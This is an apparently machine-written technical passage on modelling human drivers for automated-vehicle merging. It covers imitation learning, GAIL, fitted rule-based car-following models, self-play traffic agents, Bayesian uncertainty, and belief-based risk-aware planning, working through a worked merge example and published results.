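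The choice of recordings can also change the learned probabilities. Motorway drivers mostly stay in lane, so a model trained on all their driving predicts almost no sideways movement. Arbabi and colleagues therefore selected equal numbers of lane changes and lane-keeping episodes, 6,000 in total. This does little harm in their model because it receives the driver's target lane as an input. But balancing the merge recordings in the same way, with as many drivers holding as yielding, would change the learned probability of yielding from 85% to 50%.

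### Behaviour cloning and its compounding errors

*Behaviour cloning* treats driving as a prediction exercise. The recordings become a list of pairs, each with a state s and the action b that the driver took in it. Training adjusts the parameters θ of the model to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(b_t | s_t),

which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. For the merge, with a single probability *y* of yielding, the loss is −170 log *y* − 30 log(1 − *y*), and its minimum is at *y* = 0.85. If the state also records whether the driver has already closed the gap once, the same loss gives each group its own recorded share. A neural network extends this to continuous states by giving similar answers in similar situations, which is a guess wherever recordings are thin.

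Real drivers choose an acceleration from a continuous range rather than one of two labels, so the model must output a probability distribution over that range. A single bell curve fits poorly when some drivers brake and others speed up, because its peak can lie at a gentle acceleration that nobody chose. Bronstein and colleagues use a weighted mixture of eight bell curves, and Arbabi and colleagues use five.

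The weakness of cloning is that errors grow when the model drives for several seconds on its own predictions. The model is trained only on states that human drivers reached. A small steering error takes the car slightly off the path that people follow, where the model has less data and makes a larger error, which takes the car further away. This mismatch between the training states and the states the model later visits is called *covariate shift*.

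Errors can grow quickly if the model doesn't recover from its mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε in each familiar state, and does everything wrong after its first mistake. A first mistake in the first of T steps makes all T steps wrong, a first mistake in the second makes T − 1 steps wrong, and so on, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most ε × T(T + 1)/2. With ε = 0.001 and ten steps a second, this bound is about 5 wrong steps in ten seconds and about 20, four times as many, in twenty seconds. If the model recovered after each mistake, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

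The effect is large enough to interfere with experiments. Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, trained cloned drivers on simulated traffic around an oval track but tested them only on the straights, with the steering fixed, because a model that left the road might take extreme actions and make the comparison meaningless. One remedy is *dataset aggregation*, in which an expert supplies the right action for each state that the model strays into, but the drivers in a recording are not available to do this.

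A cloned model can also learn the wrong cause. A driver's acceleration changes little within a tenth of a second, so a model that receives the driver's previous action can predict the next one well by copying it, without learning what made the driver brake. Arbabi and colleagues counter this during training by feeding the model its own previous prediction and substituting the recorded action only when the prediction drifts too far from it.

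Cloning gives the planner the term π(b | s), which turns a Markov game into an MDP. Errors do not compound if the vehicle observes the driver afresh each time and predicts only her next action, but a merge takes several seconds, so planning one requires predicting a sequence of actions. Arbabi and colleagues use the model to generate such sequences. Their planner compares 100 candidate plans for the automated car, each against 50 sampled plans for the human drivers, then carries out the first 0.3 seconds of the best one and starts again. Each round took 0.465 seconds on a modest graphics card, which is slightly too slow for a moving car.

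### Adversarial imitation

*Generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, lets the model drive during training, so that it meets the consequences of its own errors. It needs a simulator and a second network, the *discriminator*, which learns to distinguish the model's driving from the recorded driving. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write the objective as

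min_π max_D Σ_{s,b} [ρ_π(s, b) log D(s, b) + ρ_H(s, b) log(1 − D(s, b))].

Here ρ_π(s, b) is how often the model is in state s and takes action b, and ρ_H(s, b) is the same frequency for the human drivers. D(s, b) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the pair came from the model. Training alternates between improving D and changing the policy so that D is more often wrong.

In the merge, suppose the model currently yields 60% of the time and people yield 85%, with the situation equally common in both sets of driving. The best discriminator then puts the probability that a yield came from the model at 0.60/(0.60 + 0.85), or about 41%, and the probability that a hold did at 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%. Because the discriminator rates yielding as more human, the model gets more reward for it and yields more often. Both probabilities are 50% when the model also yields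 85% of the time.

GAIL compares how often states occur as well as the action taken in each state, so it penalises a model that drifts to the edge of the road even if each steering movement was nearly right. According to Bronstein and colleagues, GAIL's error grows in proportion to the length of the drive, while the worst-case error for cloning grows with the square of that length.

In the early tests, which used the US-101 recordings, Bhattacharyya and colleagues replaced one recorded car per run with a model that observed its surroundings through 20 simulated distance-measuring beams and chose an acceleration and a rate of turn. They measured how far its position, speed and place in the lane departed from the real driver's, and how often it collided, left the road or braked hard. Cloned models were competitive over short periods, but their errors then accumulated. GAIL models stayed on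 the road for much longer and had fewer collisions. The GAIL model with a memory came closest to the human data on every measure of undesirable driving except hard braking, because it rarely took extreme actions. This exception matters for a conflict bound, which partly concerns hard braking.

A hand-written driving rule designed never to collide had about the same collision rate as this GAIL model, probably because the surrounding cars replayed their recorded movements and could not fully react to the car under test.

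When Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the single-driver model to control more and more cars in the same scene, its accuracy fell rapidly because each car now had neighbours that drove slightly unlike people. Their multi-agent version, PS-GAIL, treats traffic as a Markov game and trains one shared network in all the controlled cars at once. Training adds ten cars every 200 rounds and ends with 100. With this method, accuracy declined much more gradually as the number of controlled cars grew. PS-GAIL assumes that every driver has the same reward and that this reward depends only on the state and the driver's own action. The researchers acknowledge that neither assumption holds in real traffic, where, for example, a driver may want to change lanes only if others are not doing so.

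Another version, *reward augmented imitation learning* (RAIL), adds fixed penalties to the discriminator's reward. The penalty is R for a collision or leaving the road, and R/2 for braking harder than 3 m/s². A smoother variant starts to penalise the driver half a metre from the road edge and at 2 m/s² of braking. RAIL followed the recorded trajectories more closely than PS-GAIL and produced fewer collisions, road departures and hard stops. However, penalising hard braking can also remove hard braking that occurs in real driving, so a conflict probability computed with such a model could be too low.

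Bronstein and colleagues later applied the adversarial method at a much larger scale, with more than 100,000 miles of driving. Their model controls the automated car, but their comparison of training methods is also informative for driver models. The table gives the percentage of ten-second segments with a collision for three models, all of which received the intended route as an input.

| Training method | Recorded route, others replayed | New route, others replayed | New route in busy scenes, others replayed | Same busy scenes, others react |
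|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 4.9% | 11.1% | 32.3% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial | 1.3% | 4.8% | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Both combined | 0.7% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 7.3% |

Adversarial training reduced collisions in every column, and adding the cloning loss reduced them a little further. The last two columns show that replacing eight replayed road users with reactive ones roughly halved the collision rate, with no change to the model under test. Some of the collisions with replayed cars were artificial, because a real driver would have braked. But the lower rates are too optimistic if the reactive road users give way more readily than people do, and the table does not show how much each effect contributed.

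GAIL produces a policy, so a planner can get action probabilities from it, as with cloning. But training rewards driving that looks human in simulation, and the probabilities match human frequencies only if training reaches its ideal end point. In one experiment that Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe, a GAIL model reproduced the differences between aggressive and passive drivers for about ten seconds and then drifted towards average driving, which is a poor guide to the 15% of drivers who hold their speed.

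### Fitting the parameters of a hand-written rule

Engineers wrote rules for car following long before they had networks to learn them. The *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM) computes a driver's acceleration as

a = a_max × [1 − (v / v_des)⁴ − (d_des / d)²],

with d_des = d_min + τv − vr / (2√(a_max × b)).

Here v is her speed, d the gap to the car ahead, and r that car's speed minus hers. The driver's parameters are her desired speed v_des, her smallest acceptable gap d_min, her preferred time gap τ, her maximum acceleration a_max and her comfortable braking b. The first fraction makes her stop accelerating as she approaches her desired speed, and the second makes her brake when the gap is smaller than she wants.

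*A Gray Box Model for Characterizing Driver Behavior* (Jung, Senanayake and Kochenderfer, 2022) lists values for a normal driver: a desired speed of 33.3 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a minimum gap of 2 metres, a maximum acceleration of 1.4 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². Suppose a driver with these values is travelling at 20 m/s when a vehicle enters 20 metres ahead of her at the same speed. She wants a gap of 32 metres, so she brakes at about 2.4 m/s². If only her time gap changes, to 0.75 seconds, she wants a gap of 17 metres and accelerates slightly instead of making room.

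A companion rule called MOBIL decides when to change lanes. A driver changes lanes if two conditions hold. Her own gain in acceleration, plus a *politeness* factor times the gain or loss of the drivers behind, must exceed a threshold, and the new follower must not have to brake harder than a safe limit. With the normal limit of 2 m/s², MOBIL would forbid the merge into the 20-metre gap, because the driver behind would have to brake at 2.4 m/s². Neither rule covers the central decision in the merge example, which is whether to slow down for a vehicle that is still on the ramp. IDM responds only to the car ahead in the same lane, so the modeller has to add a rule for this.

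Hybrid models keep the rule and learn its parameters from recordings. Jung and colleagues did this for lane changes and car following on a busy highway. They first made both rules random by letting the acceleration vary around the IDM value and replacing the lane-change threshold with a probability that rises with the advantage of changing. They then learned a distribution over four parameters for each vehicle: desired speed, amount of random variation, politeness and readiness to change lanes.

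Nobody can observe these parameters directly, so the researchers used *expectation-maximisation* to estimate their distribution. This method starts with a guessed distribution and alternates between two steps. The first uses the current guess to compute how probable each parameter value is, given each movement the vehicle made. The second replaces the guess with the distribution that best fits those probabilities. Each round raises the likelihood of the recorded movements or leaves it unchanged, and the process stops when the likelihood no longer improves. A related approach keeps a full posterior over a driver's parameters and updates it during the encounter.

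The fitted model's average distance from the true position was 1.62 metres over five seconds and 5.93 metres over ten, compared with 4.22 and 14.05 metres for the rule with its standard values. Particle filtering, another fitting method, was marginally more accurate with all the data but less accurate with 50 points per vehicle (3.38 metres against 2.71). With only the first 10 points of each track, neither method clearly improved on the standard values. An automated vehicle that has just detected a driver has similarly little data, so it would have to start with parameters learned from other drivers.

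Fitting the rule to data also removed its main safety property. With standard parameter values, the simulated drivers never collided, but with the fitted models they occasionally did because their actions are random. Some randomness is necessary because real drivers vary, but these collisions come from the form of the noise, not from recorded crashes. A hybrid model gives a planner a formula that is quick to compute and easy to inspect, with few uncertain parameters. Its errors come from the rule as much as from the data, and more recordings do not correct a rule that omits yielding.

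### Traffic agents trained by self-play

Since these studies, research on learned driver models has largely moved to simulated traffic, where the aim is to fill a scene with road users who behave like people. A common benchmark is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. *ECoSim* (2026) describes the task as simulating up to 128 road users for eight seconds, 32 times per scene. Simulations are scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they match the recording in nine features of motion, interaction and position on the road. SUMO, a widely used simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 test set, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

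The leading imitation models divide movement into short standard pieces and predict the next piece for every road user from everything that happened before, much as a language model predicts the next word. They are realistic but slow. In *self-play*, copies of one policy learn by driving among each other, with rewards for reaching a destination and penalties for crashing. This requires no recordings of human behaviour, and a small network is enough. But a policy trained only with copies of itself can learn conventions that people do not share.

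Recent work ties self-play to human data. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) rewards each car for actions to which a pretrained imitation model assigns high probability, and penalises it for departing from that model's distribution. On the Waymo validation set, plain self-play scored 0.710, SPACeR 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. SPACeR simulated about nine times as many scenes per second as the imitation models. Its position errors were 4.1 metres, compared with 1.5 for the best imitation model and 12.7 for plain self-play.

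A small amount of human data can be enough for this purpose. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then froze it. They then trained a new policy from scratch through 20 billion steps of self-play, about 63 years of simulated driving, with a penalty for deviating from the frozen policy. They tested the new policy in 10,000 unseen scenes, where it drove one car while all other road users replayed their recorded movements.

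| Policy | Driving data imitated | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Imitation model | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions to a third of the self-play figure, though the car left the road more often. With ten minutes, total collisions rose. The researchers took the "human" driving from the Waymo car that made the recordings because its data are usually the most precise, so the sample may not represent the variety of drivers around that car. The replayed cars could not respond, so the test shows whether the policy fits in among people, but not whether it reacts as a person would when somebody merges in front of it.

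Both methods base their penalty on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p, but they put the human distribution on opposite sides. This changes how strongly they penalise a model that omits rare behaviour. In the example, 85% of drivers yield and 15% hold their speed. For a model driver who always yields, the divergence used by Cornelisse and colleagues, D(human‖model), is infinite because the model gives zero probability to something that people do. The one used by Chang and colleagues, D(model‖human), is only log(1/0.85), or about 0.16, and their additional reward for probable actions is highest for this driver. A model trained with the second kind of penalty can therefore omit the drivers who hold their speed, who are the only ones who cause conflicts in the example.

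Other researchers refine imitation models by trial and error in simulation. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the Waymo realism score as the reward, which raises the score but makes it less useful as independent evidence of realism. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports both the standard score, which covers selected road users, and how often all moving road users collide, leave the road or break traffic rules.

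For the merge, these agents are most useful as a simulator for training and testing the vehicle. Engineers could place the merging vehicle in front of a simulated driver a thousand times and count how often she yields. This would give them a precise estimate of the simulated driver's probability of yielding, but they cannot tell from a realism score of 0.74 or 0.77 how close that probability is to a real driver's.

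### Judging a driver model

Researchers usually report the average distance between a driver model's predicted positions and the recorded ones, such as the 1.62 metres of Jung and colleagues. This average can be small even when the model predicts the wrong response. In an example from Siebinga and colleagues, a model wrongly predicts that a driver will collide with a car in the next lane. The error is small because the predicted path may lie only a short distance to the side of the real one.

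Ranking models by average distance error can even put the worse model first, as the merge example shows. Suppose a driver who yields slows down at 0.5 m/s², and one who holds keeps a constant speed. Over five seconds, their positions differ by 2.1 metres on average. A model in which everyone yields is wrong for 30 of the 200 recorded drivers, so its average error is 0.15 × 2.1, or about 0.31 metres. It also predicts no conflicts, so it misses every dangerous driver. A model in which drivers yield at random 85% of the time matches the recorded frequency, but its prediction differs from the actual driver's choice in 25.5% of encounters. Its average error is therefore about 0.53 metres, and it ranks lower.

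Siebinga and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, propose a three-step check of driver models against human driving. The modeller first selects comparable situations from naturalistic data, such as all lane changes, without picking individual cases by hand. The modeller then compares *tactical* behaviour, meaning which manoeuvre the model performs. Finally, for the cases in which the manoeuvre was plausible, the modeller compares *operational* behaviour, meaning how the model performs it. For car following and lane changes, Siebinga and colleagues use the time gap and the time to collision because earlier studies of human drivers relied on these quantities.

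They tried the procedure on a model replicated from an existing planner for automated vehicles. The model assumes that a driver maximises a reward with four parts: keeping her speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other cars. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the weight of each part from her recorded driving. The researchers extracted 5,581 left lane changes from highD and fitted the model to each one separately, which succeeded in 3,279 cases. They then put each fitted model back into its original situation, with perfect knowledge of how the surrounding cars would move.

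| Behaviour of the fitted model | Share of 3,279 cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human did | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

With the failed fits included, the model reproduced the human manoeuvre in 1,318 of 5,581 cases, or 24%. When it did change lanes, its average time gap to the car ahead was 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 seconds for the human drivers.

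The collisions happened because the assumed reward measured danger by distance alone. In many recordings, the driver moved into a lane close to another car, which this reward penalizes. The learning method could explain her choice only by giving collisions little weight. When the learned model drove, it stayed in its lane, where the penalty was lower, and ran into the car ahead. More data would not have corrected this, because the fault was in the measure of danger. The researchers suggest a measure based on time to collision instead.

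The 40% figure applies to one model, with one recorded lane change per driver and a planning horizon of only a fifth of a second, not to driver models in general. The study also did not connect the model to a planner, so it does not show how many of the wrong predictions would have led to a dangerous decision. The result matters because the model came from published work and had never been checked this way, and because it failed under conditions chosen to favour it.

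A planner that relies on probabilities needs a further check, because a model can produce plausible manoeuvres in the wrong proportions. The modeller can group encounters not used in training by situation and compare the predicted number of drivers who yield with the actual number in each group. The grouping is essential because errors in different groups can cancel out. In the merge example, a model that gives every driver an 85% chance of yielding is exactly right overall, but it predicts that 34 of the 40 drivers who had already closed the gap once will yield, and only 22 did.

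## Representing uncertainty about a driver with Bayesian models

The 85% in the merge example leaves two things uncertain. The first is how often drivers on this ramp yield in general, because 200 encounters give only an estimate. More recordings would reduce this uncertainty. The second is how readily the approaching driver will yield, because some drivers yield far more readily than others, and this uncertainty can be reduced only by watching that driver.

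Bayesian models express both unknowns as probability distributions and update them with the same rule. After an observation, the probability of each possibility is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability of the observation if that possibility were true.

### How often drivers yield

Let *y* be the share of drivers who yield. The modeller first chooses a *prior*, a distribution for *y* before seeing any recordings. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If encounters are independent, the probability of a sequence with 170 yields and 30 holds is y¹⁷⁰ × (1 − y)³⁰. Multiplying by the uniform prior doesn't change the shape of this function, and scaling it to a total probability of 1 gives a *Beta distribution* with parameters 171 and 31. A Beta(α, β) prior becomes Beta(α + k, β + n − k) after k yields in n encounters, so α and β act like counts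 of yields and holds from earlier encounters.

The mean of this posterior is 171/202, or about 0.847. About 95% of its probability lies between 0.79 and 0.89, so this range is a 95% *credible interval*. (The frequentist intervals in the next section are instead defined by how often the procedure that produces them captures the true value.) Under this posterior, the probability that *y* is below 0.8, the minimum needed to meet the 1% limit, is about 4%.

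For more than two possible responses, the *Dirichlet distribution* replaces the Beta. Suppose that 150 of the 170 drivers who yielded slowed down and the other 20 moved to the next lane. With a starting count of one for each response, the posterior is Dirichlet(151, 21, 31), and the average probabilities of slowing, moving over and holding are 74.4%, 10.3% and 15.3%. If the modeller adds a fourth response that no recorded driver showed, such as swerving, its average probability is 1/204, or about 0.5%, which is nonzero only because of the prior.

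### Uncertainty in neural networks

Counting works for a handful of situations. For continuous speeds and distances the modeller needs a neural network, and an ordinary network gives the same 85% whether 20 or 20,000 similar encounters support it. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights w instead of one fixed value for each. Its prediction averages over all the weights that the data D leave plausible:

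P(yield | s) = ∫ P(yield | s, w) p(w | D) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practical methods approximate it. One method gives every weight its own mean and spread, and fits these to bring the resulting distribution as close as possible to the true posterior. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) point out in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* that this doubles the number of parameters. They used *dropout* instead, which switches off a random selection of connections. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, to prevent overfitting. If it stays on afterwards, repeated passes with the same input give different outputs, and the spread of those outputs estimates the epistemic uncertainty. This approximates the posterior more crudely, with each connection randomly either kept at its trained strength or removed.

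An *ensemble* consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks are plausible fits to the data rather than true samples from the posterior, but the spread of their predictions also indicates uncertainty. Suppose five networks put the probability that a driver yields at 84%, 86%, 85%, 83% and 87% in a familiar situation, and at 60%, 95%, 99%, 75% and 96% in an unfamiliar one. The average is 85% in both situations, but it is less reliable in the unfamiliar one because the predictions vary so widely.

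Disagreement between networks does not measure the aleatoric part, the variation that remains among drivers in the same situation. Lee and colleagues train a second output σ² for this, alongside the prediction μ, by minimising

Σ [(y − μ)² / σ² + log σ²],

where y is now the recorded action. A larger σ² reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction, but the second term makes it costly to claim high uncertainty everywhere.

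Lee and colleagues tested a network that steered a simulated one-fifth-scale car at 5 m/s from camera images, after training on the actions of a conventional controller. When an unfamiliar kind of obstacle came into view, the uncertainty rose and the system handed control back to the conventional controller in time to avoid it, but they found that the uncertainty rose far later than would be ideal. The test concerned unfamiliar images, and a driver who looks ordinary but behaves unusually may be harder to detect.

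Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving*, learn a reward function with dropout and subtract a multiple of its uncertainty from the reward, so that training steers the vehicle away from unfamiliar situations. Delavari, Khalil and Kwon (2025), in *CARIL*, consider such methods computationally expensive. They give a single network an extra output that sorts the steering angle into one of 11 bins, and use the probability of the most likely bin as the network's confidence. This takes less computation, but a single network can assign a high probability to one bin even in a situation that was not in its training data.

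None of these approximations guarantees a spread of the right size, so the modeller has to test the *calibration* of the predictions. Comparing the predicted and actual numbers of yielding drivers tests the average prediction. To test the spread, the modeller also predicts a 95% range for each group of new encounters. Over many groups, about 95% of these ranges should contain the actual number. For example, the Beta posterior above predicts that about 42 of the next 50 drivers will yield, with a 95% range of roughly 36 to 47, which allows for both uncertainty about *y* and chance variation among the 50 drivers. The test should include encounters from ramps or cities that the modeller left out of training, because a network can be well calibrated on familiar roads and overconfident elsewhere.

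### What kind of driver is approaching

The 160 recorded drivers who had not closed the gap earlier count as cooperative, and the other 40 as uncooperative. Of the cooperative drivers, 92.5% yielded, compared with 55% of the uncooperative ones. When a vehicle first detects a driver, it has no evidence of her type, so it starts from a probability of 0.8 that she is cooperative, the share of cooperative drivers in the recordings.

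The vehicle now moves towards the lane marking and watches her. Suppose a cooperative driver slows down in response with probability 0.9 and an uncooperative one with probability 0.3. If she does not slow down, the probability that she is cooperative falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.22 ≈ 0.36.

This probability is the vehicle's *belief* about her type. If her early reaction matters only through her type, she will yield with probability 0.36 × 0.925 + 0.64 × 0.55, or about 69%. The risk of a conflict if the vehicle goes is then up to 1.6%, so it has to wait. If she does slow down, the belief rises to 0.92 and the risk falls to 0.5%. The vehicle may go whenever the belief is at least two thirds.

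Watching the driver before merging reduces risk. An automated vehicle that merges only after the driver slows down gives up 22% of its merges, but the probability of a conflict per encounter falls from 0.75% to 0.4%.

Merge planners use more detailed versions of this calculation. Kruse and colleagues carry the uncertainty about the driver's cooperation level through the planning calculation. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) addresses both unknowns from the start of this section by combining a behaviour model learned in advance from many recorded drivers with hidden variables for how aggressive and attentive each nearby driver is.

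### Planning with a belief

A vehicle with a belief of 0.36 should act differently from one with a belief of 0.92, even if all positions and speeds are identical. The belief therefore has to be part of the planning state. Including it also restores the Markov property, because the belief contains everything that earlier observations revealed about the driver's type. Before moving towards the lane marking, the planner can calculate that the belief, currently 0.8, has a 78% chance of rising to 0.92 and a 22% chance of falling to 0.36.

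Including the belief lets the planner account for the information an action would reveal. In the merge game, the vehicle's payoffs are 1 for a merge, −2 for an aborted merge and 0 for waiting. If the initial belief is only 0.6 at a busier hour, the risk of going is 1.1%, so without further information the vehicle must wait, with a payoff of 0. If it first probes by moving towards the marking, the driver slows down with probability 66%. When the driver does so, the belief rises to 0.82 and the vehicle may go, with an expected payoff of 0.57. The probe is therefore worth 0.66 × 0.57, or about 0.38, and the vehicle should make it if the loss in time and comfort is smaller than that. If the initial belief is 0.8, the vehicle may go at once for an expected payoff of 0.55. Probing first would give slightly less, about 0.54, but with fewer conflicts.

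Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, compared five planners to measure the benefit of different treatments of hidden driver types. Their simulated vehicle had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre. The other drivers followed the IDM and MOBIL rules, with parameters between timid and aggressive values. A run counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or drove slower than 15 m/s. The researchers ran 5,000 simulations for each setting of the trade-off between safety and reaching the lane.

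| Planner's assumption about other drivers | Result |
|---|---|
| All have average parameters | Often reached the lane, with many unsafe runs |
| Parameters change at random at every step | Very safe, but never reached the lane in more than 80% of runs |
| The current average estimate is exact | Usually better than the first two, but still overconfident |
| Parameters are uncertain now and known after one step (QMDP) | Better than relying on the average estimate |
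| Parameters stay uncertain and observations reveal them gradually (POMCPOW) | As good as QMDP or better |

The second planner has the same flaw as a merge model in which the driver chooses afresh every second. Neither can learn anything lasting about her. QMDP does use the whole belief, but it evaluates every action as if the driver's type will become known one step later, whatever the vehicle does. It therefore never gives up reward to learn her type, and would not make the probe in the merge example. This was a small handicap in the freeway test, because the vehicle could reach its lane without giving up reward to probe.

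The advantage of full belief planning also depended on how strongly drivers' traits were correlated. If a driver's desired speed revealed all her other parameters, the last three planners performed almost as well as one that knew every driver's parameters. If the parameters were unrelated, QMDP clearly outperformed the average estimate, and POMCPOW clearly outperformed QMDP. The setting was favourable because the simulated drivers followed the same rules that the planner used to predict them. The simulation was also designed so that collisions could not occur.

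*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two ways to encourage probing in a planner. The explicit way adds a reward for expected information. The implicit way, used in the calculation above, includes future belief updates in the plan, so information counts only if it improves later decisions. The planner in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) plans a probe when the remaining ambiguity about a driver could endanger safety, and checks the risk of the probe itself while driving. That check matters because probing a driver can mean moving closer to their car.

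### Choosing an action under a posterior

The planner still needs a rule for turning a posterior into a decision. The table applies four rules to the Beta posterior of the merge example, with *q* at its worst value of 0.05.

| Rule | Result | May the vehicle go? |
|---|---|---|
| *Expected cost*: average over the posterior | Conflict probability 0.77% | Yes |
| *Chance constraint*: at most a 5% probability that the risk exceeds 1% | Probability 4% | Yes |
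| *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR): average over the worst 5% of the posterior | Conflict probability 1.05% | No |
| *Worst case over a credible set*: lowest *y* in the 95% credible interval | Conflict probability 1.03% | No |

Expected cost gives the right probability for a single merge, but it does not reflect how little data there may be. If 17 drivers had yielded in only 20 encounters, the average would be 0.91% and the vehicle could still go. Since *y* is the same in every merge on this ramp, an error in it would affect the whole fleet. The chance constraint limits the probability of such an error but not its size, so the 4% could come from values of *y* just below 0.8 or close to zero. CVaR accounts for the size. The worst case over a credible set also protects against errors in *y*, but it leaves out all values outside the set and gives full weight to the least plausible value inside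 it. It is the closest of the four to the robust value of an interval model.

CVaR can also protect against errors in a driver model that gives only a single probability for each outcome. Ge, Schürmann and colleagues use this property in *Risk-aware motion planning for automated vehicle among human-driven cars*. At caution level α, the CVaR of a cost is the highest expected cost that an imagined opponent could produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by up to 1/(1 − α), with the total kept at 1. In the merge, the model gives a 15% probability that the driver holds. At α = 0 the opponent cannot change this, so the calculation uses the model's probability as it is. At α = 0.1 the opponent can raise it to 16.7%, which gives a conflict probability of 0.83%, and at α = 0.25 to 20%, which gives exactly 1%. From α = 0.85 the opponent can make the driver hold every time, so the calculation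 becomes a worst-case one that no longer depends on the model's probability.

Ge and colleagues show the effect in simulated lane changes at 16 m/s, with the automated car starting 8 metres ahead of a human driver in the next lane. The automated car cut in immediately at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.9 it stayed in its lane for two four-second manoeuvres, until it was further ahead. These are single demonstrations without collision statistics, and the researchers state that the method cannot guarantee collision avoidance. The method also provides no way to choose α, which should reflect how wrong the driver model might be.

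*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) adjusts the planner's caution during the encounter as its belief about the driver changes. The paper describes the driver by a single number θ and defines *clarity* as 1/(1 + variance of θ). The planner requires the CVaR of the safety margin to exceed a base value plus a multiple of the variance, so it keeps more distance when θ is more uncertain. The paper's α is the share of worst outcomes, so its value of 0.05 corresponds to a caution level of 0.95 in the notation of Ge and colleagues. A penalty for low clarity encourages probing at first and fades as the belief sharpens.

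They compared the full method with simpler versions in 2,880 simulated merges and intersection crossings:

| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate treated as exact | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| CVaR with a fixed margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probing without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Probing with the adaptive margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

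Treating the estimate as exact was the least safe choice. The fixed margin was the safest but left more manoeuvres unfinished. Relaxing the margin as the belief became more certain increased speed but led to some additional collisions. In a separate comparison with four existing planners, the full method collided in six of 500 merges (1.2%) and the next best in seven (1.4%), a difference too small to rank them. Computing time in those merges averaged 0.32 seconds per decision, three times the length of a simulation step.

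### A planner for forced merges

*Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines most of these parts. In a forced merge, the vehicle's lane is ending, so it may have to get another driver to let it in. At each step, the planner considers 162 trajectories for the vehicle, which differ in whether and when it starts a three-second lane change and whether and when it abandons the change. Each car in the target lane can follow one of 81 acceleration profiles.

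A leader–follower game similar to Li's intersection model predicts how the other drivers respond. A driver who intends to proceed is a leader and one who intends to yield is a follower, but these roles do not determine who ends up in front. The vehicle incurs a large penalty for running off the end of the ramp, so its incentive to merge grows as it nears the end. A leader in the model anticipates this and slows down to protect herself.

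Solving the game at every step would take too long, so Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate its solutions. They used dataset aggregation, with a game-solving program as the expert. The network therefore imitates the drivers in the game, and any difference between them and real people remains.

The planner does not know each driver's role in advance and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. After every step it updates

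P(role | movements so far) ∝ N(r; 0, W) × P(role | earlier movements),

where r is the difference between the observed movement and the one predicted for that role, and N is a bell curve with covariance W. A role that predicts the movement well gains probability. The update assumes that a driver keeps the same role throughout the merge.

The planner then picks the trajectory with the highest expected reward under these beliefs, subject to a chance constraint. For each nearby car, it adds up the probabilities of the roles for which the trajectory would be unsafe. The total over all cars must not exceed ε, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1. For example, if there is one nearby car and cutting in front of it would be unsafe if its driver is a leader, the vehicle may do so only if the probability of that role is at most 10%. The vehicle follows the chosen trajectory for one step and then repeats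 the calculation, which took about 0.2 to 0.26 seconds on average.

The constraint covers only uncertainty about the role. For a given role, the planner predicts a single trajectory for the driver, without the random deviations that the belief update allows for. The 90% figure therefore does not account for a follower who brakes later than predicted. The permitted 10% is also ten times the limit in the merge example, although it applies to a plan that the vehicle can still abandon.

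Liu and colleagues first tested the planner against three simulated cars that behaved as leaders or followers. It identified the roles correctly and used them to decide when to merge. It waited for the cars to pass if all three were leaders, merged behind one or two leaders if the next car was a follower, and went ahead of the cars if all three were followers.

Next, they replaced these cars with IDM drivers, whom the planner still classified as leaders or followers. It merged successfully in all four cases they describe. In one, no driver intended to yield, but all three kept a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The planner classified the second car as a probable follower and merged ahead of it. This label did not match the simulated driver's behavior, but it was useful because the large gap left room to merge.

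The last test used 198 merges from the US-101 recordings, with the planner in control of the merging vehicle.

| Outcome | Merges |
|---|---|
| Merged safely | 193 (97.5%) |
| Reached the end of the lane without merging | 4 |
| Collided | 1 |

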